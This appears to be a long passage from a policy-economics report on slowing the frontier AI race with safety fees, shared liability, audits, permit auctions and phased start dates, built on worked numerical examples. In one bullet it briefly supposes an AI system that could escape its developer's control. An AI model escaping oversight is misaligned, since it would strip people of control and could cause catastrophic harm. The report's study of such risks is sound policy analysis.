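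Sharing the prize can replace part of the fee. If the follower got nothing, the fee needed to reach the $2,200 billion threshold would be $1,000 billion instead of $560 billion. If the follower got about 45% of the value, no fee would be necessary. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an agreement to share very large profits from AI.

Developers may also believe that they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose each thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%. Letting the rival go first then adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing $1,000 billion. This makes going first worth at least $50 billion more, and the fee has to rise by at least as much to offset it. In this version of the model, the developers that worry most about a catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry.

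Tan's central result depends on the strong assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting might lead the other to wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. A forecaster therefore needs to know what each developer thinks its rivals would do if it waited.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's model to propose a voluntary fee. A regulator would arrange deals in which developers share computing power, data or research, and would charge them for the expected harm from the faster progress that results. The money would pay for AI safety research. The proposal is unreviewed, and Kapelko acknowledges that it fails if the research speeds up capabilities too much. Developers will also join only if the fee is less than they gain from a deal. Because the fee rises with the size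 of the possible catastrophe, a fee that covered the full harm might attract nobody.

### A fee on the hazard a developer creates

Tan's developers choose when to deploy a finished system. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast they get there, which is more useful for a fee that applies throughout development. (Gan reuses the letters V and π for other quantities.)

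The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer spends a fixed 5% of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to split the rest between capability research and serving customers. A faster developer finishes earlier but has learned less about safety by the time it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any developer eliminates what all of them stood to gain.

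V, which Gan calls the value of a month, is the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the sum of the monthly risks of a catastrophe over the whole race. A cumulative hazard of 0.01 means a probability of almost exactly 1%, but at higher levels the probability is noticeably lower than the hazard. For example, a hazard of 1.39 means a 75% chance.

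In Gan's main example, three developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning. Finishing a month earlier than its rivals raises a developer's chance by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize makes up half of the industry's value, this adds 2.5% to what the developer expects to gain. Getting the money a month sooner adds another 0.25%. On the other side, each developer creates only a third of the industry's hazard, so its own month of delay reduces the total by V ÷ 3. It keeps speeding up until V ÷ 3 reaches 2.75%, which means that V is 8.25%. For any number of developers N, the condition is

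V = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

If the developers had to follow a common pace, nobody could get ahead, and they would choose the pace best for them jointly. They would count the whole hazard and stop speeding up when V reached r, or 0.25%. Gan also considers a race with no contest, where a lottery picks the winner, and one where each developer counts all the hazard it creates.

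| Case | V at which developers stop speeding up | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but counting all the hazard they create | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Coordination | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan's paper does not include a safety fee. The extension that follows adds one, and its results are not Gan's. Suppose each developer pays a fee proportional to the hazard it creates, and let f be the fee divided by what that hazard already costs the developer itself. The developer then counts its own expected loss 1 + f times, and the condition becomes

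V = (N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π) ÷ (1 + f)

With three developers, a fee that covers the harm to the two rivals has an f of 2. It lowers V from 8.25% to 2.75%, which reproduces Gan's case where developers count all the hazard they create and the risk of catastrophe is 33%. Reaching the coordinated pace requires a V of 0.25% and therefore an f of 32, so the fee must be 16 times as large relative to the developer's own loss. The larger fee is needed because it must offset what developers can gain by taking the prize from one another, as well as the harm to rivals.

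Suppose each developer expects to gain $200 billion from the race. A developer that adds one percentage point to the hazard loses $2 billion itself and costs its two rivals a combined $4 billion. The smaller fee is therefore $4 billion per percentage point, and the larger one is $64 billion. At the coordinated pace, each developer creates about two percentage points of hazard and pays $128 billion under the larger fee, or almost two-thirds of what it expects to gain. A much higher rate could lead it to abandon development.

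The larger fee equals the corrective tax for a catastrophe that would cost everyone except the developer $6.4 trillion. A real catastrophe could easily cost more. Gan's coordinated pace is best only for the developers, and a pace that also protected the public might be even slower.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

These figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates of what real developers would do. The 18-month race and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers spend half of their computing power on capability research and that the prize is half of the industry's value, then chose κ to make the model fit. The model can therefore show only what would follow if developers raced this fast.

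Gan also tried a full-speed risk of 25%. The racing value of V is then about 1.7%, or 6.9 times the coordinated value, so reaching the coordinated pace requires an f of 5.9. That is only about three times the fee that covers the harm to rivals, compared with 16 times in the main example. Charging just enough to cover that harm would cut the risk from 25% to about 8%, compared with 4% under coordination. A regulator that relied on the main example could set the fee several times too high for this case.

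Delay might also be less useful than Gan assumes. In the model, delay reduces risk because developers learn more about safety before they reach each level of capability. If they learned nothing during the delay, a slower race would only add months of exposure. A fee on hazard would then give developers a reason to hurry, while a fee on speed would still slow them down, which would be a mistake.

When the race lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes developers choose to use half of their computing power for capability research. If κ stays at its original value, they use 95%, the most the model allows. A small fee might then have no effect, while a larger one could slow them sharply.

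A government worried about foreign rivals might not accept the coordinated race, which takes over four years longer than the uncoordinated one. If the common pace could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best pace would still leave a 47% risk.

### Why safety audits alone may not slow the race

In September 2026, the heads of Nvidia and of five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or provisions on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

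Audits could still reduce risk by making developers do more safety research. In Gan's model, if every developer spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. At the coordinated pace, the same safety spending would reduce the risk to 4%. If audits made safety research more productive, developers would again race faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

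The first of these responses leaves no computing power for customers, because customers bring in no revenue in the model. That is hard to believe of companies that depend on sales. The general problem is more plausible, because a developer whose system becomes safer has less to fear from going faster. A fee on hazard would limit this response, because going faster would increase the bill. Gan does not model how well the audits would detect problems, so the accord could be more useful than these results suggest.

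### When only one developer slows down

If a fee restrains only one developer, competition for sales can lead its rivals to expand. A race to be first also changes the rivals' incentives. When one developer falls behind, each rival is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down. But with three or more developers, an extra month's lead also raises each rival's chance of winning by more than it did before, which is a reason to speed up.

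For a small change by one developer, Gan finds that the rivals slow down if

Π ÷ B > N × (N − 2)

and speed up if it is smaller. Π is the prize, and B is what each developer earns whether or not it wins. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be more than three times B, which is half of the industry's total value. With five, it has to be more than 15 times B, or three-quarters of the total. A small fee on one of five developers would therefore make the other four race faster unless winning was worth far more than everything else they could earn.

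Gan's main example has three developers and a prize of exactly three times B, so a small restraint on one of them has no effect on the others. A large restraint does slow them somewhat:

| Restrained developer's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Risk if one developer slows down | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

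In each case, restraining one developer reduces risk less than a third as much as restraining all three. A regulator that could charge only one company should expect a correspondingly small benefit, even if that company responded exactly as planned.

Real developers can slow down for a while when a rival does and see whether the rival stays slow, but the developers in this model can't, because they choose one speed for the whole race.

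### Restraint without a fee

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that observe each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and a catastrophe can happen only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. If the leader slows down, the follower can catch up, after which both can advance at the pace of safety research.

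Whether developers keep pace with safety research depends on the risk. When the risk is low, they can't sustain that pace, because either firm would gain by racing. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing at all times no longer is. In between, both are equilibria, as in the earlier example of two developers and a $20 million fee. The size of the risk therefore affects the race, which it could not in Tan's model.

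Suppose, using invented figures, that racing at full speed for a year raises a firm's profit by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Suppose also that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and that the risk is constant whenever a firm is ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that firms can't sustain restraint if the risk is below 5% a year, and that constant racing is not an equilibrium if the risk is above 10%.

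The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. A fee that rose as a developer moved further ahead of safety research should have a similar effect. Such a fee might be enough to sustain restraint that would otherwise fail, so it might be lower than a fee that had to hold back each developer regardless of what the others did. Faster safety research also makes restraint easier to sustain, which is a reason to spend the fee revenue on that research.

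### Hidden capabilities

Restraint is harder to sustain when developers can't see what their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose new models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. The delay makes no difference when the risk is low, since restraint fails anyway, or high enough to deter racing by itself. At intermediate risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough.

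In the example, suppose the firms also discount future profits at 30% a year. The longest delay that still allows restraint is then as follows:

| Annual risk while ahead of safety research | Longest delay before release |
|---|---|
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |

A fee that applies only on release could make this problem worse. A developer might keep a powerful model internal, use it to help build the next one, and owe nothing until much later. Its rivals would also learn about the model later. Charging for internal models, or at least requiring developers to report them, would avoid this.

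Gan considers a much more open case, in which every developer publishes its capability research immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would bring the danger closer for all of them, so they would slow to the coordinated pace without a fee. Gan describes this as an ideal case. In practice, developers would publish late and withhold some results, and foreign rivals could read what they did publish.

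### The number of developers

In Gan's model, each developer races harder when there are more of them, because each has more rivals to take the prize from and creates a smaller share of the total hazard. The risk is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four, by which point they are racing as fast as the model allows. These figures assume that adding a developer does not by itself add to the total hazard. If every developer brings its own danger, each may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples with one to five developers.

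*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. It finds that when more firms share a fixed total of resources, the industry devotes more of them to speed and AGI is more dangerous if it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market's value is below a critical level, but above that level they race even though they expect to lose by achieving it, much as in Tan's suicide region.

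This may give a regulator a reason to accept a flat fee that drives out one of four developers, even though customers would then pay higher prices. In Gan's model, the exit would lower the risk from 81% to 75%. But that assumes the departing company's computing power leaves the race with it. If the other three bought its data centres, they could move faster, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether this also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. So a forecaster would need to know who was likely to get the data centres.

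## What developers know about risk that the regulator does not

The earlier examples relied on figures that a real regulator would have to get from the companies. Only the market leader knows that three weeks of testing would cost it $90 million. A forecast also depends on what a release is worth to the company and how dangerous the company thinks the model is, because a developer that sees no danger won't worry much about liability. The regulator can ask for this information, but a company has a reason to distort its answers if they affect the fee.

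### Talking the fee down

Suppose two developers each have a model that carries 30 units of risk, on some agreed measure, before any safety work. For each developer, the cost of removing one more unit rises steadily from zero to $30 million. Each unit the two developers leave in place raises the harm from the next unit by $1 million. The regulator asks both developers for their costs, works out how much risk they would leave at each possible fee per unit, and sets the fee equal to the harm from the last remaining unit.

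If both companies are honest, the fee is $20 million per unit of risk. Each company removes 20 units, spending $200 million on safety work and $200 million on fees for the other ten. If one company instead claims that its costs are half what they really are, the regulator expects it to remove all its risk at a fee of $15 million per unit, and sets that fee. Each company then removes 15 units.

| Reports | Fee per unit ($m) | Units of risk left | Each company's total bill ($m) | Harm ($m) |
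|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 20 | 20 | 400 | 200 |
| One halves its costs | 15 | 30 | 338 | 450 |
| Both halve their costs | 12 | 36 | 288 | 648 |

The company saves $62 million by lying because its report affects the fee. If there were a thousand developers, and harm were scaled so that the fee under honest reporting was still $20 million, the same lie would save it about $67,000.

If the regulator hands out free permits for risk instead of charging a fee, companies gain by exaggerating their costs. A company that doubled its reported costs would get 18 permits instead of 10, and its safety bill would fall from $200 million to $72 million. A rival that reported its costs honestly would get 6 permits, and its bill would rise to $288 million.

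*Tell the Truth or Not?* (Requate, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed polluters about their costs before trading in sulphur dioxide permits began, and that the companies either exaggerated or overestimated them. The agency then set the limit on emissions much too high. AI developers could also misstate their costs, describing safety work as cheap when a government is discussing a fee and as ruinous when it is discussing a compulsory standard. A forecaster should compare what a company says in each setting.

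### The ratchet effect

After a year, the regulator in the example can see that each company removed 15 units and work out the true costs from that. If it plans to revise the rule, the companies have a reason to disguise what they do as well as what they say. Economists call one form of this the ratchet effect, in which a firm performs below its ability now because doing better would lead the regulator to demand more later.

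Martin Weitzman modelled it in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A firm earns a bonus b for each unit by which it beats a target, and each year the target moves up by a fraction λ of the amount by which the firm beat it. One more unit this year earns b now but makes every later target harder, so its net value is

b × r ÷ (r + λ)

where r is the yearly discount rate. Suppose a developer saves $20 million in fees for each unit of risk it removes beyond a required amount. If the regulator raises that amount each year by 30% of any excess, and the discount rate is 15%, removing one more unit is worth only $6.7 million. With the costs above, the developer would remove about seven units instead of 20.

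In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole assumed that a regulator cannot promise to ignore what it learns about a firm's costs. A low-cost firm may then imitate a high-cost one. Suppose the developer that loses $10 million for each week of testing releases one model a year. It must either test for three weeks, at a cost of $30 million, or pay a $100 million charge. After the first year, the regulator will review the rule once and fix it for five years. If the developer tests without difficulty, the regulator will conclude that testing is cheap and require six weeks. If the developer pays the charge, the regulator will keep the requirement at three weeks.

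Paying the fee costs the developer $70 million more than testing in the first year, but saves it $30 million in each of the next five. Those savings are worth $101 million at a 15% discount rate, so the developer pays the fee and releases an untested model. A forecast that compared only the $30 million cost of testing with the $100 million fee would wrongly predict that the developer would test.

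A developer may do more or less safety work than it otherwise would, depending on how the regulator uses what it learns about costs. In the two-developer example, the regulator lowers the fee if it sees evidence that safety work is cheap, so a company might do extra work in the first year to look efficient. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether evidence of cheap compliance will lead to a lower fee or a stricter rule.

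A regulator could prevent the ratchet effect by promising not to change the rule, but few governments could keep that promise while AI capabilities grow this fast. The regulator could instead base each company's requirement on its rivals' performance, an approach Andrei Shleifer analysed in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). A company could then no longer ease its own requirement by underperforming, though five companies might find it easy to underperform together.

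### When the two sides disagree about danger

A developer may also honestly see much less danger than the regulator does. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examine how this affects a corrective tax. Their model has one developer and two periods. In the first, the developer can release its AI system to everyone or to a limited number of users (a beta test). A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases the system fully or withdraws it. Total harm rises with the number of users, and the developer is at least as optimistic as the regulator.

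One kind of tax charges the developer afterwards for the harm that occurred. This leads to the best outcome if the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs and the developer can pay. But suppose a release would earn $1 billion, and the regulator expects $1.5 billion of harm while the developer expects $500 million. The developer expects to make $500 million after tax, so it goes ahead. Raising the rate enough would stop this release, but no rate would deter a developer that expected no harm.

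The other kind charges in advance for the harm the regulator expects. A $1.5 billion bill stops the release whatever the developer believes. In the model, a tax can always get the final decision about release right, because the regulator can charge nothing for a system worth releasing and take all the revenue from one that isn't.

The size of the beta test is harder to get right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testing on a million users would certainly show whether a system is safe, and that a quarter as many would give a 50% chance of showing it. (The chance rises with the square root of the number.) Each test user brings an expected net loss of $1,000 to society, and knowing the answer is worth $1 billion. A test on m million users is then worth, in millions of dollars,

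1,000 × √m − 1,000 × m

which is highest when m is 0.25, or 250,000 users.

An advance tax can make the developer count the full $1,000 per user. But an optimistic developer expects the test to clear its system for a profitable release, so it might value the test result at $1.6 billion and test on 640,000 users. An extra tax of $600 per user would bring it back to 250,000. The right extra tax would be only $200 per user for a developer that valued the result at $1.2 billion. The regulator can't tell which developer it faces, and the one with the higher valuation would gain by claiming the lower one.

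Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage scheme. The regulator first decides whether a system is safe enough for full release. If not, it allows a test on up to a set number of users, 250,000 in their example. Every optimistic developer would like to test on more, so they all test on exactly that number, and the regulator doesn't need to know what any of them believes. In the second stage, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

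The scheme also works when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by capping the tax in each period at that period's revenue. A tax on actual harm then fails even if both sides agree about the danger. An advance tax still leads to the right decision about final release, because the cap matters only for systems that should not be released, and the tax takes all the revenue from those. But it makes tests too large, because once the tax has taken all the revenue from a test, adding more users costs the developer little or nothing and still provides valuable information.

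This result does not rule out all safety fees, because the taxes that fail charge a fixed rate per user. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax that jumps sharply whenever a developer departs from the approved number of users would work as well as their scheme. A charge for untested release works in much the same way if it exceeds anything the release could earn, although at that level it is effectively a ban.

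The proposal also depends on conditions that may not hold for frontier AI:

- The regulator's own estimate of the danger decides everything, so the scheme carries out the regulator's mistakes faithfully.
- Both sides see the test results. Guerreiro and colleagues are explicit that they are studying honest disagreement and not hidden knowledge. When developers know much more and the two sides otherwise mostly agree, they think a charge for actual harm works well.
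- A limited test does limited harm. This is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but a system that can escape its developer's control might be too dangerous to test on a thousand people.
- There is only one developer, so nobody loses a race by testing.

Developers sometimes limit a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the testing they have in mind.

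Adding rivals may not make companies more forthcoming. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) describe a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. In the model, more competition makes it harder for the regulator to get reliable information, so the regulator approves fewer beneficial innovations.

### Making honest reports pay

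Other economists have tried to design rules under which a company does best by telling the truth. In 1977 Evan Kwerel proposed combining tradable permits with a subsidy. The regulator collects companies' cost reports and uses them to set both the number of permits and the subsidy, which it promises to pay for every permit a company holds but doesn't need.

In the two-developer example, permits are cheapest when both companies report their costs honestly. The regulator then issues 20 permits and offers a subsidy of $20 million for each unused one, and permits trade at $20 million. If both companies report half their true costs, the regulator issues only 12 permits, and scarcity raises the price to $24 million. If both report double their true costs, it issues 30 but offers $30 million for each unused permit, so nobody will sell for less.

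But Kwerel's scheme assumes that no company can influence the permit price by itself, so it needs many firms, as Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1980) point out in *On Imperfect Information and Optimal Pollution Control*. It also becomes unwieldy if different firms' pollution does different kinds of damage, and honesty is sure to be a company's best policy only if the others are honest too. All of these are problems for frontier AI, where one of five developers could corner the permits and one model's risk may be very different from another's.

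Dasgupta and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the total harm plus the costs that its rivals bear, adjusted by an amount that its own report can't affect. The cheapest choice for the firm is then also the cheapest for society, so it gains nothing by lying, whatever the others report. This works with any number of firms, even two, but firms could still gain by agreeing on their reports in advance.

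Montero (2006), in *A simple auction mechanism for the optimal allocation of the commons*, claims to solve that problem too, with an auction that refunds part of what each firm pays. With the two developers, call them A and B, it works like this:

1. Each company reports its costs, which tell the regulator how much it would pay for each permit. It may leave only as much risk in place as it has permits for.
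2. The regulator issues permits until one more would do more harm than it is worth to the companies. That gives 20 permits at $20 million, so each company buys ten for $200 million.
3. The regulator works out what A's permits cost everyone else. Without A, B would have had 15 permits, and B's safety costs plus the public's harm would have come to $225 million. With A in the auction, they come to $400 million. A is responsible for the difference, $175 million.
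4. The regulator refunds the other $25 million to A, and does the same sum for B.

A's total bill is $375 million, counting $200 million of safety work. If A had halved its reported costs, it would have got no permits and spent $450 million removing all its risk. If it had doubled them, it would have got 18 permits and a total bill of $423 million. For a single company, the share refunded is

1 − D ÷ (D' × L)

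where L is the number of permits, D the total harm and D' the harm from the last permit. In this example that is a half, compared with an eighth for each of two companies.

Now suppose A and B collude. Their best plan is for A to bid for both and pass half the permits to B. A buys 20 permits for $400 million and gets half of that back, so the pair pay $200 million instead of $350 million. The regulator loses $150 million, but the companies still leave 20 units of risk. Their combined payment now equals the harm they do, so they have no reason to misstate their combined costs. Ordinary auctions with a single price are much more vulnerable to collusion. Klemperer (2002) explains that colluding bidders can offer very high prices for slightly less than their agreed shares, so that anyone who tries to take more must pay a high price.

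Requate and colleagues tested Montero's auction on 623 students in Malaysia, who played firms in industries of one, two or three. Each player knew how much their firm would pollute without regulation and reported an amount to the regulator. Players almost always told the truth under Montero's rules. They exaggerated when permits were free, and that system produced the worst results of the three. They understated their pollution when they had to pay the full price with no refund, but with two or three firms the reports were close to the truth and the outcome was as efficient as under Montero's auction.

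That last result is consistent with the two-developer example, where a lie saved $62 million, because the developers there paid a fee. A company paying a fee can report low costs and then do as little safety work as it likes, but a company that buys permits has to keep the number of permits its report earned it. If A had to do that and paid full price, it could save at most about $6 million by lying. A regulator that bases a fee on companies' reports should therefore hold the companies to them.

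All these schemes need a common unit of risk, which exists for pollution but not for frontier AI. They also assume that a company knows its own costs, as the students did because the experimenters told them.

### Choosing from a menu

A regulator can also learn from which rules a company chooses. In March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer proposed in *The Wall Street Journal* that AI companies choose between two tracks. The first has lighter rules but requires the company to give a certified auditor full access. The second does not require this access but makes the company strictly liable for the full cost to society of any harm.

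Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion, and a safe developer has a 1% chance of causing one and a risky developer 5%. The audit costs $50 million, and a company whose auditor finds a serious fault loses another $1 billion. The safe developer expects to pay $50 million on the audit track and $100 million on the liability track, so it chooses the audit. The risky developer expects to pay $500 million on the liability track, so it will choose that track only if it thinks the auditor has more than a 45% chance of finding the fault. If the chance is lower, both developers choose the audit and the regulator learns nothing from their choice.

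The proposal can work with five companies, or even one, because no company's choice changes the terms for another. Collusion would gain them little unless the regulator adjusted the terms according to who chose what. The proposal is much less attractive for catastrophic risk, because a company that knows its model is dangerous chooses the track without inspection, and the company couldn't pay for a catastrophe. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe would at least choose the audit.

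Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, design a menu of licences that unsafe companies should refuse altogether. A company pays to enter the market and picks a licence, and how much it can then earn depends on its model's test results. Suppose entry costs $100 million, and a model can earn $150 million if it passes and nothing if it fails. A company with a 90% chance of passing expects to earn $135 million and enters, while one with a 50% chance expects $75 million and stays out.

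Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu can separate the two groups perfectly only under certain conditions. One is that any mixture of two unacceptable models is also unacceptable. Otherwise a company could pass by answering some requests with one unacceptable model and the rest with another. The regulator must also control what a licence is worth. If passing were worth $5 billion, the entry fee in the example would have to be between $2.5 billion and $4.5 billion to have the same effect.

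### Charging everyone for the total harm

Sometimes a regulator can measure the total harm but can't tell who caused it. A typical case is a group of farms whose fertiliser runs into the same river. Kathleen Segerson studied this problem in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1988) and proposed charging every farm according to the total pollution in the river. AI developers could pose the same problem if, for example, many fraudsters used AI-generated text that investigators couldn't trace to a particular model.

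Each developer has to pay the full marginal harm, not a share of it. If two developers split a $20 million fee on each unit of total risk, a developer would save only $10 million by removing a unit, so both would remove too few. If each pays the full $20 million, both remove 20 units, which is the right amount. But each then also pays for its rival's risk, so each owes $400 million when the total harm is only $200 million.

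A small newcomer would also owe $400 million, however little risk it added. *A Montero auction mechanism for regulating unobserved use of the commons* criticises Segerson's taxes for distorting decisions to enter or leave an industry and for being vulnerable to collusion. It proposes auctioning licences with refunds, as Montero does, and then taxing the gap between the licences issued and the total the regulator observes.

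Collusion here makes companies too cautious. Each unit of risk costs the two developers a combined $40 million, while removing even the most expensive unit costs only $30 million. If they can agree on a plan, they remove all the risk. Each then spends $450 million on safety work and pays no fee, compared with $600 million each in safety work and fees if they act separately. In another version of Segerson's fee, each company pays for all of the harm. The developers would again leave 20 units of risk if they acted separately, but 12 if they acted together.

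Suter, Vossler, Poe and Segerson tested fees of this kind in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters* (2008), with small groups of participants playing polluting firms. Groups that couldn't communicate kept total pollution fairly close to the efficient level. Groups that could communicate cut it below that level, as firms that maximise their joint profit would.

Developers can talk to each other, and with so few of them, an agreement would be easier to reach than among the many farms in a valley. A regulator worried about catastrophe might welcome the extra caution from such an agreement, but the developers might achieve it by jointly withholding useful models, which would also let them charge more for the ones already on sale.

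### Making rivals pay for a catastrophe

Even when the company that caused a disaster is identified, it may be unable to pay for all the damage. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other frontier developers should then cover the rest. The proposal is based on US state guaranty associations, in which insurers pay the claims of a member that has failed. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, estimated from figures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

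In the earlier example, a developer with $20 billion in assets had a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and refused to buy a $500 million safeguard that would save it only $200 million in expected losses. Under Friedman's proposal, its rivals would face the other $180 billion, an expected cost of $1.8 billion. They could pay the remaining $300 million for the safeguard and still be $1.5 billion better off. It would be easier for four rivals than for 400 to agree on who pays.

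Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, share safety tools, agree on common practices and perhaps insure each other, as large US law firms do. Developers know far more than a regulator about what to look for. Such agreements could raise competition concerns, so Friedman suggests the law might include an explicit antitrust exemption.

A company may take more risks if others pay for them. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the company responsible has spent everything it has. That company is then no better off than under ordinary liability, where the public bears the excess. But Friedman also sees reasons to rescue some companies before that point, such as one close to a safety breakthrough, and suggests that the payments could be loans.

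The formula for dividing the cost is a weaker part of the proposal. Computing power, model size and revenue mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe the same share as before unless the formula also counted the testing. The scheme also depends on courts finding developers liable, as Friedman acknowledges. It raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it. Five companies could not pay for a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the US $16 trillion.

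Friedman argues that shared liability would also ease the race between developers, but Tan's model of a race to deploy suggests that it could make the race worse. With the figures used earlier, two developers without any liability each try to deploy first once the system is worth $333 billion. If a catastrophe would cost the first to deploy $200 billion in damages, that threshold rises to $667 billion. If its rival would also have to pay $100 billion, waiting becomes less attractive and the threshold falls to $500 billion. Shared liability would give each company a reason to stop a rival's dangerous deployment, but it would slow this race only if the companies could do so, which would require them to let competitors inspect their unreleased models.

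## What firms do before a fee takes effect

Governments usually announce a charge months or years before anyone has to pay it. If the regulator announces its $100 million charge on untested releases in the spring and applies it from the following January, the five developers have most of a year to prepare for, avoid or fight it. An anticipation effect is any change in their conduct during that time.

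| Response before the start date | When it is attractive | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Release early | Models already on sale escape the fee | Higher if the company cuts safety work to meet the date |
| Delay a release | The fee will soon fall, or the rules are unclear | Usually lower for a while |
| Invest in safety | Preparation is slow and the fee looks certain | Lower |
| Stay under a threshold | The company is already close to it | Depends on whether smaller companies and models are safer |
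| Relocate | The fee depends on where the company works, whoever its customers are | Little change |
| Adopt voluntary rules | Good conduct might persuade the government to drop the fee | Lower if the company keeps its promises |
| Lobby | The company hopes to change the rate, scope or date | Depends on the result |

### Moving a release date

Suppose the fee applies only to models released on or after 1 January. Each developer has already chosen the launch date that suits it best, so moving a launch by a few days costs little, but each further week costs more than the one before. A simple formula for the cost of moving a launch by Δ weeks is

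½ × k × Δ²

where k describes how fast the cost rises. If k is $2 million, moving a launch by one week costs $1 million, by five weeks $25 million, and by ten weeks $100 million.

A launch planned for T weeks after 1 January has to move by T weeks to escape a fee of F. That is worth doing if

T < √(2 × F ÷ k)

which is ten weeks for a $100 million fee. A developer that would otherwise pay therefore brings forward every launch planned for the first ten weeks of the year. These launches all come at the end of December, since moving them any further would cost more and save nothing.

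A developer that can pass the tests cheaply has less reason to launch before the fee starts. The company that loses $10 million for each week of testing can avoid the fee by testing for three weeks, at a cost of $30 million, so it brings forward only the launches planned for the first five and a half weeks of the fee. The market leader would lose $90 million by testing, so it brings forward launches planned for the first nine and a half weeks. Cheaper tests would therefore reduce early launches as well as the cost of complying.

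The formula treats early and late launches alike, which is doubtful because a developer can hold back a finished model for ten weeks but may be unable to finish one ten weeks early, however much it spends. It might instead release an unfinished preview to a few customers in December and claim the exemption for the full version in March. The law's definition of a release could then matter more than k.

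### Models already in use

The incentive to hurry disappears if the fee also applies to models already in use on 1 January. The developer then owes $100 million whenever it launches, and launching Δ weeks early raises its total cost to $(100 + Δ²) million, so keeping the original date is cheapest.

A discount for existing models brings much of the problem back. If developers pay half the fee on those models, launching early saves $50 million and the window is seven weeks. If they pay 90%, the window is still about three weeks.

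Companies will object to paying for a model they released when there was no fee. However, testing an existing model may cost them less than testing a new one, because they can keep selling it during the tests. A regulator could charge for existing models but give developers a few months to test them first.

The EU's AI Act has a much longer transition period. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a $100 million fee had the same terms, a developer that launched a model before the start date could pay two years later. At a 15% discount rate, the delay would save it $24 million, enough to justify moving up launches planned for the first five weeks after that date. If the developer expected to retire the model within two years, it would save the full $100 million.

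Another option is to phase the fee in, with companies paying the rate in force on each model's release date. If the fee rises in four steps of $25 million, three months apart, companies bring forward the launches planned for the five weeks after each step. Twice as many launches move as with a single start date, but by half as much on average. If the fee rises smoothly over a year, every launch that year comes forward by about a week. A smooth rise avoids a December rush but gives companies a long period of low fees.

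### The green paradox

Economists have studied rising charges most closely in the market for fossil fuels. *Public policies against global warming* (Sinn, 2008) argued that a carbon tax that rises over time can speed up global warming. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now and invest the money, or sell it later. If extraction costs nothing, the owner does equally well either way when the price of oil rises at the interest rate.

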